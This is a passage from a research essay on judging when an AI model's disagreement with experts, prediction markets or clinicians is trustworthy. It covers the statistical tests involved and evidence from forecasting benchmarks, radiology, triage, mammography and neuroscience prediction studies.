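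ΔLL isn't suitable as a reward. If a model multiplied all its log-odds by ten, it would become wildly overconfident, but the regression would undo the change and ΔLL would stay the same. A model with a high ΔLL can improve a combined forecast, but its stated probabilities may still be badly wrong.

### How many disputed claims are enough

Suppose disagreement means that the model and the experts are on opposite sides of 50%, and the model is really right in 60% of such disputes. To distinguish this from 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs

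$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2$$

or about 195 independent disputed claims. If experts dispute one claim in ten, that means resolving nearly 2,000 claims. The number falls to about 47 if the model is right 70% of the time, and rises to about 780 if it is right 55% of the time.

When the model always forecasts p and the experts always forecast e, the average Brier gain is zero if the frequency of true claims is exactly halfway between p and e. With forecasts of 80% and 25%, the model does better if more than 52.5% of the claims come true. If its 80% is correct, about 23 claims are enough to show that it is ahead. But if the model forecasts 60%, the experts forecast 40% and the model is correct, the evaluator has to distinguish 60% from 50%, which again takes about 195 claims. Halving the gap between the forecasts roughly quadruples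 the number of claims needed, so a record of small disagreements is weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

Real disputes involve many different pairs of probabilities. For these, economists usually apply the test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995, which divides the average gain by its estimated standard error. The calculation has to allow for forecasts that overlap in time. If a model forecasts a year ahead every quarter, the same surprise can affect four forecasts in a row. Lerch and colleagues describe versions of the test that include the correlations between neighbouring gains.

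Claims can also be related because they depend on the same theory. Suppose a model predicts that drugs targeting a certain protein will succeed less often than experts expect, and therefore disagrees with them on 20 trials. Whether it is right about the protein will probably decide most of those disagreements. The 20 trials may therefore provide little more evidence than one trial would about how well the model judges other theories.

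If disputes come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes within a group, a standard formula puts the number of claims needed at 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the number for independent claims. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 195 claims become about 720. If the model always gets every claim in a group right or every one wrong, the evaluator needs 195 groups. The correlation is hard to estimate from a few groups, so it is safer to assign claims to groups before any outcomes are known and calculate the uncertainty from the results of groups rather than of individual claims.

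### Testing many models, or testing repeatedly

If an evaluator runs independent tests on 20 models that are no better than the experts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one model will seem to beat the experts. Trying several margins, subsets or scores for one model causes the same problem.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. A milder one, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 5% × k/M, where k is its place in the order and M is the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. On average, no more than 5% of them should be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Dominus applied this method to 527 ForecastBench entries and found none that demonstrably beat the market price.

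Two entries beat the price before the correction. Dominus argues that their results can stand uncorrected because other people, not his own search, had singled them out. This is reasonable for the median of a group of expert human forecasters, which was the obvious comparison from the start. It is less convincing for the other, an AI system called Cassi, because a hypothesis chosen in advance is exempt from the correction only if the data used to choose it are separate from the data used to test it. The benchmark's organisers had singled out Cassi because it ranked so high on the same kind of question, on the same leaderboard.

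Checking the results repeatedly as claims resolve also produces false alarms. If an evaluator runs a 5% test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

The betting version of the log gain solves this problem. If the experts' probabilities are correct, no betting strategy at their odds makes or loses money on average, and the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every claim and stop as soon as the model reaches $20, a total log gain of 3.0. A model that correctly assigns 40% where the experts assign 25% would typically need about 55 claims to reach $20. Kumon, Li and colleagues proposed this kind of test for rain forecasts in *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012), with a bettor who learns from past errors how to bet.

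Reaching $20 is evidence that the experts' probabilities were not exactly right, but few people would have believed they were. It doesn't establish that the model is better on average. To test that, Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, calculate a band around the average score difference that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at every point in time, so the evaluator can stop whenever the band excludes zero. Their main method needs a bounded score, such as the Brier score, but doesn't assume that the claims are alike or that either forecaster's skill stays constant.

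This flexibility makes the bands wider than ordinary confidence intervals. Choe and Ramdas compared the news site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The bookmakers were better, but the band showed this clearly only after about 10,000 games. Telling apart two good forecasters who mostly agree may therefore require far more claims than any record of disputes with experts is likely to contain.

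### A reporting protocol

An evaluator could report a model's record against experts as follows:

1. Before collecting any forecasts, publish the claims, their deadlines, the margin that defines disagreement and the groups of claims that depend on the same theory or event.
2. Record the experts' probability, with its source and date, before the model answers. Then record the model's probability both before and after it sees the experts'.
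3. Wait for each deadline and score every claim on the list, with a gain of zero for any the model skipped.
4. Give the average Brier and log gains over all claims, with any cap on extreme probabilities, and break them down by the size of the gap.
5. For the disagreement set, show how many claims came true at each combination of the model's and the experts' probabilities.
6. Give ΔLL after correcting for small-sample bias, with an uncertainty range calculated from the groups of related claims.
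7. State how many models, margins and subsets the analysis tried, and whether the evaluator chose the stopping point in advance.

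## Evidence from forecasting against markets and crowds

Forecasting provides the best evidence so far on how AI models compare with a consensus. Questions such as whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates have undisputed answers by a known date. Prediction market prices express the consensus as a number, and past prices are recorded, so an evaluator can compare a model's forecast with what traders thought at the same moment. Thousands of such questions resolve every year, enough to include a fair number on which the model and the market disagree. But a price is only a proxy for expert opinion, and many of the people who publish these comparisons run a benchmark, work for an exchange or sell forecasts.

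### From crowds to liquid markets

According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a 2023 study found that single language models without access to news did little better than chance at forecasting. A year later, an ensemble of 12 models forecast about as well as a human crowd on 31 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, published at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS, describes a system that searched for news articles before answering. The system came close to the crowd's performance overall and beat the crowd on questions where the crowd was uncertain.

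An uncertain crowd leaves more room for improvement than a confident one. If a calibrated crowd says 50%, someone who already knew the outcome would improve on its Brier score by 0.25. If it says 97%, the expected improvement is only 0.03. But a model that wrongly moves 20 points away from a calibrated crowd scores 0.04 worse on average in both cases.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes a stronger system. Ten agents each search the news and make a forecast. A supervising agent looks for points of disagreement and runs further searches to resolve them. The last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, because language models' forecasts tend to stay too close to 50%. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

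The researchers tested it on 322 actively traded markets about politics, economics and technology, asking about each market on five dates. The system's Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. They then fitted a weighted average of the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.33 on the system and 0.67 on the price. This combination scored 0.106, better than either alone. With those weights, the model's 80% for the drug and the cardiologists' 25% would average to 43%.

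The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so how much the system adds to the price is uncertain. The five questions about each market share one outcome, so the interval is too narrow if the calculation treated them as independent.

### Searching the news and seeing the price

Alur and colleagues also tested how much search and the market price each contributed. They used 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

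| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Copying the market price would have scored 0.096, which is better than the model scored without search, even when it was given the price. With search, the model scored better than the market price without being given it.

These questions had already resolved, so a search could have turned up the answer. Search engines often misjudge when a page was written or updated, so their date filters can let later articles through. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the intended date. When they removed every suspicious response from a simpler version of the system, its score on the full benchmark barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

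A test on markets that were still open ruled out such leaks. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, compared with 0.111 for the market. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The sample was too small to distinguish the system with search from the market.

A model without search has no information from after its training data ended, while a market's final price reflects information up to the outcome. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. This is a fairer test of reasoning, but someone choosing today between the model and the market needs a comparison with today's price.

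### Calibration and profit

A model can be better calibrated than a market without being clearly more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on Kalshi, a US exchange for betting real money on events. The benchmark gives every model the same news and current market prices. On 1,367 events, GPT-5 and the market were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market.

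Llama-4-Scout was also slightly better calibrated than the market, at 0.060, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.219. About three-quarters of the events were sports, so we can learn little from these results about disputes with scientists or doctors.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the return from betting $1 on every market, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar. This loss doesn't mean the forecasts were bad, because the bettor stakes as much on a tiny disagreement with the price as on a large one, and a "yes" and a "no" contract together usually cost slightly more than the $1 they pay out.

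Profit is also a poor test of whether a model's probabilities are right, as Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain. Suppose a bettor buys 2(p − e) contracts at the market price e, where p is the model's probability, and a negative number means betting against the claim. Ignoring fees and any effect on the price, the profit once the outcome y is known is

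$$2(p-e)(y-e) = \big[(e-y)^2 - (p-y)^2\big] + (p-e)^2$$

The term in square brackets is the model's Brier gain over the market. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative, so a large disagreement can bring a profit even when the Brier gain is negative. In one of the paper's examples, the market price implies a probability of 50%, the model's forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The bettor expects to make 8 cents, but the model's expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's. The price was too low, as the model's forecast implied, but someone who adopted the 90% forecast would have been further from the true probability than someone who kept to 50%.

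A Kalshi Research employee co-wrote the paper, which also reports encouraging returns from a month of live betting on Kalshi. By the formula, such returns would be evidence that the model often picked the right side of the price, but they wouldn't show that its probabilities were more accurate.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half come from markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and a program generates the rest from data series such as stock prices. The benchmark also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

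In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

A system can be statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and still be less accurate. The institute's test estimates how often a gap like the observed one would arise by chance if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The estimate was 41% for Cassi's system, 15% to 16% for xAI's entries and 14% for Google DeepMind's. A somewhat worse system could easily pass this test, because only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved, by Dominus's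 count. The institute also warns that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that its statistical comparison with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with forecasts people made in July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, but these worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and any claim of parity should be limited to superforecasters working under those conditions.

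Good Judgment also asks whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly repeat market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. In a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, an AI system performed as well as the market, but according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

The evidence that superforecasters predict interest-rate decisions better than the market is weaker than Good Judgment suggests. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100% and the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus, which reports that its professional forecasters have led the AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly tournament,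 but those tournaments include only short-term questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a contest in which forecasters update their forecasts continuously and real decision-makers supply the questions. It argues that another one-off round would not fix the main flaw.

Dominus, a pseudonymous forum writer, compared both sides with the market price instead of with each other. As of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, with Brier scores better than the price's by 0.022 (uncorrected 95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system may therefore be as good as the superforecasters, but neither has clearly beaten the market.

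The figure of 442 is slightly unfair to the models, because the test compares their forecasts with a newer price than the one in their prompts. A model that copied the older price would have lost by about 0.008, so some of the 442 may have beaten the older price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 88% did no better than the newer price and 75% did no better than the older one.

ForecastBench runs some of its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. On its index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and higher is better, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of these models' apparent forecasting skill therefore came from the price, and their changes to it lowered their scores.

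The index can also mislead. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The questions in the pool had become harder, which lowered everyone's scores. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with a model's August score would make the model look further behind than it was.

### How much models add to the price

Vaticinus Research's June 2026 preprint estimates how much information models' forecasts add to the market price. It uses about 371,000 forecasts from ForecastBench's own runs of leading models over 25 rounds. After correction for small samples, the models added about 0.001 nats per claim (a nat is the unit of the log score with natural logarithms). Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats per claim in July 2024, the only round with published human forecasts.

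If the log score is interpreted as a betting return, a gain of 0.09 per claim turns $1 into about $6 over 20 claims, while a gain of 0.001 turns it into $1.02. The models' contribution also didn't grow from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations.

The estimate for humans is much less certain than the one for models. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models added −0.003, but the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.004 to 0.177. Prices also have known biases, such as overpricing long shots, and part of the superforecasters' contribution may come from correcting these biases.

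Fresher news may also explain some of the superforecasters' advantage. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on these 56 questions. Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the preprint used the price from ten days earlier. If so, the superforecasters could use ten days of news that the price didn't reflect, while many of the models answered from memory. But news can't easily explain the whole advantage, because the superforecasters also scored better than the newer price.

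Vaticinus Research, which itself develops forecasting systems, favours the idea that research adds information while larger models alone do not. Its evidence for this is weak. Systems from outside teams, many of which used tools or did research, added 0.004 nats on average, but the gain nearly disappears when their best round is excluded.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The AIA system appears to have added far more than 0.001 nats. Combining its forecasts with the market price improved the Brier score by about 0.005. The log score gives two to six times as much weight as the Brier score to decision thresholds between 10% and 90%, so that improvement corresponds very roughly to 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Both results can be right, because the forecasters were different. Most of the models in the preprint made a single forecast with little or no fresh news, while the AIA system made ten, chose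 its own searches and checked points of disagreement.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best combination of the AIA system's forecast and the market price gave the forecast a weight of 0.87 and the price only 0.14. The system had already been given the price, so its forecast presumably reflected most of the market's information, and adding the price again could hardly help. The low weight is therefore not a good reason to ignore the market.

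Whether an AI system beats the market also depends on the market and on how soon the event is. The AIA system beat the market price on ForecastBench, whose questions come partly from sites where nobody bets real money, but lost to it on markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded. Yang and colleagues found that some models beat the market when the event was still far off, but that the market became more accurate than the models as the event approached, because prices reflected news faster.

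*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) shows this effect of timing more clearly. The researchers had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web, but the researchers withheld the market prices. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% better than the market's just after opening and 83% worse just before closing. Overall it was 7% worse, which was the closest any model came to the market.

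In the same comparison, the size of a model's error correlated only modestly with the size of the market's, even though models learn from much the same public information that traders use. The correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the ten models. Combining model and market forecasts could therefore improve accuracy.

### When models and markets are far apart

In *TimeSeek*, Claude differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points on 303 of its 750 forecasts. Lee and colleagues counted how often Claude had the better Brier score on these 303. That happens exactly when Claude's forecast is above the price and the event occurs, or below the price and it doesn't.

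| Market price | Disputed forecasts | Claude won |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 81% |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 20% |

When the market price was near 50%, Claude did very well in its disputes with the market, with a Brier score about half the market's. But traders had no firm opinion in those cases, so there was little consensus to contradict. When traders were nearly sure, Claude lost four out of five disputes, and its Brier score was 72% worse than theirs.

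The market was also slightly off in those disputes. It gave Claude's side at most a 10% chance, and that side won 20% of the time. If the market typically gave that side 5%, Claude's score is roughly consistent with Claude typically giving it nearly 60%. A reader would have done best with a probability of around 20%, which is much closer to the market price than to Claude's forecast.

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and caution against reading too much into the subgroups. The same market can appear in the table up to five times, so the counts overstate the number of independent disputes.

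Leaked answers may have inflated the 81%. The researchers filtered search results by date, but Alur and colleagues found that such filters sometimes fail. A few leaks hardly affect an average over all forecasts, but they could make up a larger share of the disagreement set. When search results reveal the outcome, the model will tend to produce a confident, correct forecast that differs from an uncertain market's.

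Gu and colleagues report results for larger disagreements between models and markets, from thousands of forecasts by 12 models. If a model's probability for one side of a bet is at least 70 percentage points above the market's, it must be at least 70%, because the market's probability can't be below zero. A model that is calibrated in such disagreements should therefore win at least 70% of them. The table compares minimum rates like this one with the models' actual win rates. It groups the models as the paper does, by how far their forecasts differed from the market price and how their success changed with the gap.

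| Gap from the price | Minimum if calibrated | Seven mid-range models | Three that strayed most | Two that strayed least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 points | 50% | 16% | 34% | 18% |
| 70 to 90 points | 70% | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| 90 points or more | 90% | 16% | 3% | 3% |

All nine figures are far below the minimum. This is the clearest evidence so far that models can be badly overconfident when they strongly contradict a consensus, whatever their overall record. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that deviated least from the market, had average scores about equal to the market's, but they won fewer than one in five of the bets where they disagreed with it most. Such bets were only about 1% or 2% of those two models' totals, so the individual percentages are imprecise. But chance is unlikely to explain why all nine are so low.

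The models that scored best overall also disagreed least with the market price. Gemini 3 was within 15 points of the price on 94% of its bets and Claude Opus 4.6 on 89%, while DeepSeek R1, which had the worst score of the 12 models, was that close on only 59%. A good average score therefore partly reflects staying near the price, and it includes very few large disagreements from which to judge the next one.

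Even so, betting with Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 when they disagreed sharply with the market would have made money in all three rows. Their side won more often than the price implied, though far less often than their own forecasts implied. As in *TimeSeek*, the models seem to have had information that the price didn't reflect, but greatly overestimated how much it mattered. Someone could have used that information by combining the two forecasts with most of the weight on the price, but would usually have been badly wrong if they had adopted the model's number.

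A few large disagreements between the model and the market account for much of the profit. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, while Gemini 3 estimated 22%. Only 0.48 inches had fallen by 23 January, and forecasts suggested that a coming storm would add less than an inch. Gemini 3 also flagged that the market rated more than three inches as more likely than more than two, which is impossible. The total stayed below two inches.

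In that case a reader could check the rainfall figures and the inconsistent prices herself, so she didn't have to rely on the model's confidence. But Gu and colleagues picked the example from among the successes, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 together lost about nine in ten of their disputes in that range.

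## Evidence from medicine, science and question answering

Market prices provide many resolved disputes, but the traders who set them are not necessarily experts. Studies in medicine and science compare models with professionals directly. Few report how often each side was right when the two disagreed, though many report enough other figures to calculate or bound it.

Disagreements between AI and professionals can be rare. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) found that radiologists and a chest X-ray tool in everyday use disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. At that rate, it would take 3,000 X-rays to collect the 195 disagreements needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from 50%. Someone also has to decide who was right in each case, and in medicine this is often another group of doctors.

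### Radiologists against eight algorithms

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition's leaderboard detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. They took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, neither the three radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better.

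All eight algorithms classified the condition as present on 148 of the X-rays. The paper gives each radiologist's success rate on these patients, separately for those with and without the condition. The rates imply that 106 patients had it and 42 didn't, which is enough to work out how often each radiologist was right when they disagreed with the algorithms.

| Radiologist | Agreed with the algorithms | Both right | Contradicted the algorithms | Radiologist right |
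|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 89 (79%) | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| 2 | 99 | 77 (78%) | 49 | 20 (41%) |
| 3 | 133 | 99 (74%) | 15 | 8 (53%) |

Radiologists who contradicted all eight algorithms were right about half the time, in 46 of 99 readings, some of which concerned the same patients. The algorithms' unanimous verdict was right for 72% of the 148 patients, but for only 47% to 59% of those on whom a given radiologist dissented. A hospital that relied on the 72% figure would therefore have been too confident in the algorithms in disputed cases, but always letting the radiologist overrule them would have been just as wrong.

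Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They measure performance by a correlation coefficient, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, as the algorithms did here. As a group, the radiologists had no advantage in simple accuracy. Two of them were correct for 107 of the 148 patients and the third for 97, compared with 106 for the algorithms. Their opinions still added useful information. With hindsight, the best forecast for these patients would have had a Brier score of 0.203 without the first radiologist's opinion and 0.187 with it.

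The comparison can't show whether an algorithm is ever right when it disagrees with the experts, because the consensus of five radiologists defines the correct answer. If the algorithms detected something that radiologists generally miss, that would count as an error. The comparison tests only how well an individual radiologist's dissent predicts the panel's consensus. The published version also uses the algorithms' yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms were less confident in the disputed cases.

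### Emergency patients who look alike to an algorithm

Patients' later outcomes can be a more independent benchmark than a panel's judgment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) applied this benchmark to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score combines nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

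The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. Admitting only the patients with a score above 1 would have been more accurate. Based on the published rates, this rule would have avoided about 52 needless admissions per 1,000 patients and missed about 4 more patients who needed care. (The rates are rounded, so the 4 could be anything from 0 to 8.) The rule was therefore right more often than the doctors when they disagreed, but the doctors' policy is still better if missing a patient is more than about a dozen times as bad as a needless admission. When one kind of error is so much worse than the other, knowing which side was right more often is little help in deciding whom to follow.

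The researchers also tested whether the doctors' judgment could add anything to the algorithms' predictions. They sorted patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully split further using the nine characteristics and the score. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still tended to match what happened to the patients. The doctors may have noticed how ill a patient looked, which isn't among the nine characteristics, or they may have combined the characteristics in ways that a simple tree can't.

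Adding the doctors' decisions improved the forecasts only slightly, if at all. On 724 patients held out for testing, it lowered the Brier score from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors chose to admit 86% of patients, so their decisions couldn't distinguish very well between patients. A doctor's stated probability might have added more.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), also found that the doctors used information the screening tool lacked, although the tool was arguably more accurate. It concluded that better accuracy alone doesn't justify replacing the doctors.

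### Learning from past disputes when to hand over

CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google, learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to pass a scan to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a preprint of a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article. CoDoC bases each decision only on the AI's confidence score for the scan. The AI gives the same verdict to all scans with the same score, so passing one to a clinician changes the result only if the clinician disagrees.

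Suppose the AI's verdict at score z is "no cancer". Give a weight of λ to sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and 1 − λ to specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared. Handing over is then better when

$$\lambda \Pr(z,\ \text{clinician says cancer} \mid \text{cancer}) > (1-\lambda)\Pr(z,\ \text{clinician says cancer} \mid \text{no cancer})$$

Both sides of the inequality describe cases where the AI and the clinician disagree. CoDoC therefore estimates, for each level of the AI's confidence, whether clinicians who contradicted the AI were right often enough to justify handing the case to a clinician. Past cancers are scarce, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With fewer than 1,000 past cases to learn from, smoothing worked better on new scans than choosing the thresholds that had performed best on those cases.

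Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had cancer. In one setting, it passed 15% of the scans to a single reader. Compared with the AI alone, specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.5%, while sensitivity fell slightly from 64.9% to 64.4%. This meant about 660 fewer false alarms and two more missed cancers. Most of the improvement presumably came from readers who correctly overruled the AI's alarms. However, the main results don't show how often the reader or the AI was right when they disagreed, and CoDoC may also have used a different cut-off for the scans it left to the AI.

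The AI's confidence can also reveal weaknesses that CoDoC has no direct information about. Among women over 70, the AI raised clearly more false alarms than the reader, and CoDoC deferred more of their scans to clinicians even though age was not one of its inputs. This recovered much of the specificity lost by the AI, but CoDoC still did no better than the reader for this group.

The researchers tested five commercial systems that used chest X-rays to decide which patients in Dhaka should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Confidence was much less useful for the two strongest systems. CoDoC could barely improve on either AI alone, even when the researchers fitted it to the same cases they tested it on and let it hand over up to ten separate ranges of scores.

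The radiologists may still have been right in some cases where those two systems were wrong, but the confidence scores couldn't identify those cases. The patient's history or the radiologist's own confidence might have identified them, but CoDoC used neither.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* builds on CoDoC's approach to assess liver scarring. Its model did better than radiologists on early scarring but worse on cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, so here the stage of scarring gives some indication of which to follow.

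The mammography and tuberculosis studies differ in how well they could show that the AI was right when it disagreed with a radiologist. In one American set of mammograms, a woman counted as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within 120 days. If the AI detected a tumour but the radiologist cleared the woman, she would usually not have had a biopsy in that time, so the study would have recorded the AI's correct warning as a false alarm. The British study followed women for 39 months, longer than the three years between screenings, so a later screening could confirm the AI's warning. The tuberculosis study was fairer still because everyone in it had the laboratory test, regardless of the radiologist's or AI's findings.

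### Predicting the results of experiments

In science, an experiment can settle a dispute without a panel. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs an abstract with a version whose results have been changed but still sound plausible. The 171 neuroscientists tested chose the real version 63.4% of the time, and language models chose it 81.4% of the time on average. A model's choice was the version whose text it predicted better.

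The paper doesn't report how often a model was right when it disagreed with an expert, but their accuracies set a lower limit. If they never got the same question wrong, the model alone would be right 366 times in 1,000 comparisons and the expert alone 186 times, so the model would be right in 66% of their disagreements. Any shared mistakes would raise that percentage. If their errors were independent, it would be 72%. The real figure is probably close to that, because the questions that experts found hard were only weakly related to those that models found hard (a correlation of 0.15). Among models, the correlation was 0.75, so a second model's agreement would be much weaker evidence than an expert's.

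On BrainBench, therefore, the models were usually right when they disagreed with a professional. But each disagreement was with a single neuroscientist, who may have known little about the particular experiment, rather than with an expert consensus. If the experts' errors were independent and all questions equally hard, a majority of five experts would be right about 74% of the time. The models would then be sure of being right in at least 58% of disagreements, down from 66%. Counting only the fifth of answers for which experts rated their own knowledge highest raised the experts' accuracy only to 66.2%.

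The correct answer in BrainBench is the result reported in the published abstract. Some of those results may not replicate. A model that has learned what neuroscientists tend to report could score well without being right about the brain.

Luo and colleagues call both the models and the experts calibrated, meaning that accuracy rose with confidence. They measured a model's confidence by the difference in how well it predicted the text of the two versions. That difference isn't a probability, so the result shows only that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

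Confidence was informative enough to help resolve disagreements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combined 503 judgments by the neuroscientists with those of three Llama 2 models on 100 further questions, which GPT-4 had helped to write. The method weights each answer by the respondent's confidence and by how well that respondent's confidence predicted correct answers on other questions. Adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models, although the models were more accurate than the humans.

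When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and counted only the answers, adding a human no longer reliably helped. This is expected for a team of one human and one model, because if each side's vote has a fixed weight, the team always gives the answer of the side with more weight. Any improvement from adding the human must come from disagreements in which the human's confidence outweighed the model's, and the human must have been right in more than half of those. The researchers report only each team's overall accuracy, so we can't tell how much more than half.

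The same researchers found that confidence made no difference to human-machine teams recognising objects in distorted photographs. They chose models that were not the best on BrainBench, because a much better model leaves a human little to add. Stronger models may therefore gain less from an expert's disagreement than these did.

### Learning from a cautious AI

People who see an AI's confidence may become more or less confident in their own judgment. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells were to be blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer each time. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's opinion after each judgment. Finally, they took a test without the AI.

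All participants saw output from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but each of three groups saw it in a different form. The first group saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious given the AI's accuracy. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and fell below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

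Calibration error, as defined in Murphy's decomposition, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups. The participants had started out far too confident, and the cautious AI seems to have made them less confident in general, but they didn't learn which cells they should doubt more.

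The results don't show what people did when they and the AI disagreed, but the accuracies again give a lower bound on how often the AI was right in those disputes. The novices were right about 70% of the time, so the AI must have been right in more than 80% of the disputes. Its corrected probabilities were the better guide to whether to follow it in a dispute, since the cautious ones understated its reliability. A display that leads people to doubt themselves appropriately can therefore give them too little reason to trust the AI. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's work on alignment raised a related problem for people who are still using the AI.

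These results may not apply to professionals, who have had years to learn how far to trust their own judgment. The study also used only cells that three specialists in blood diseases had classified unanimously, and it treated their classification as the truth. This leaves out cells that the specialists disagree on, which would be the most interesting test of an AI's dissent.

### When models disagree with each other

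*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, discussed earlier, shows how a model's stated confidence behaves when another model disagrees with it. The models' confidence had an error of about 0.10 when they were right and 0.50 when they were wrong. The study covers 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of two models started with the right answer. The models exchanged arguments for up to five rounds, and in each round they kept their answer or adopted the other's.

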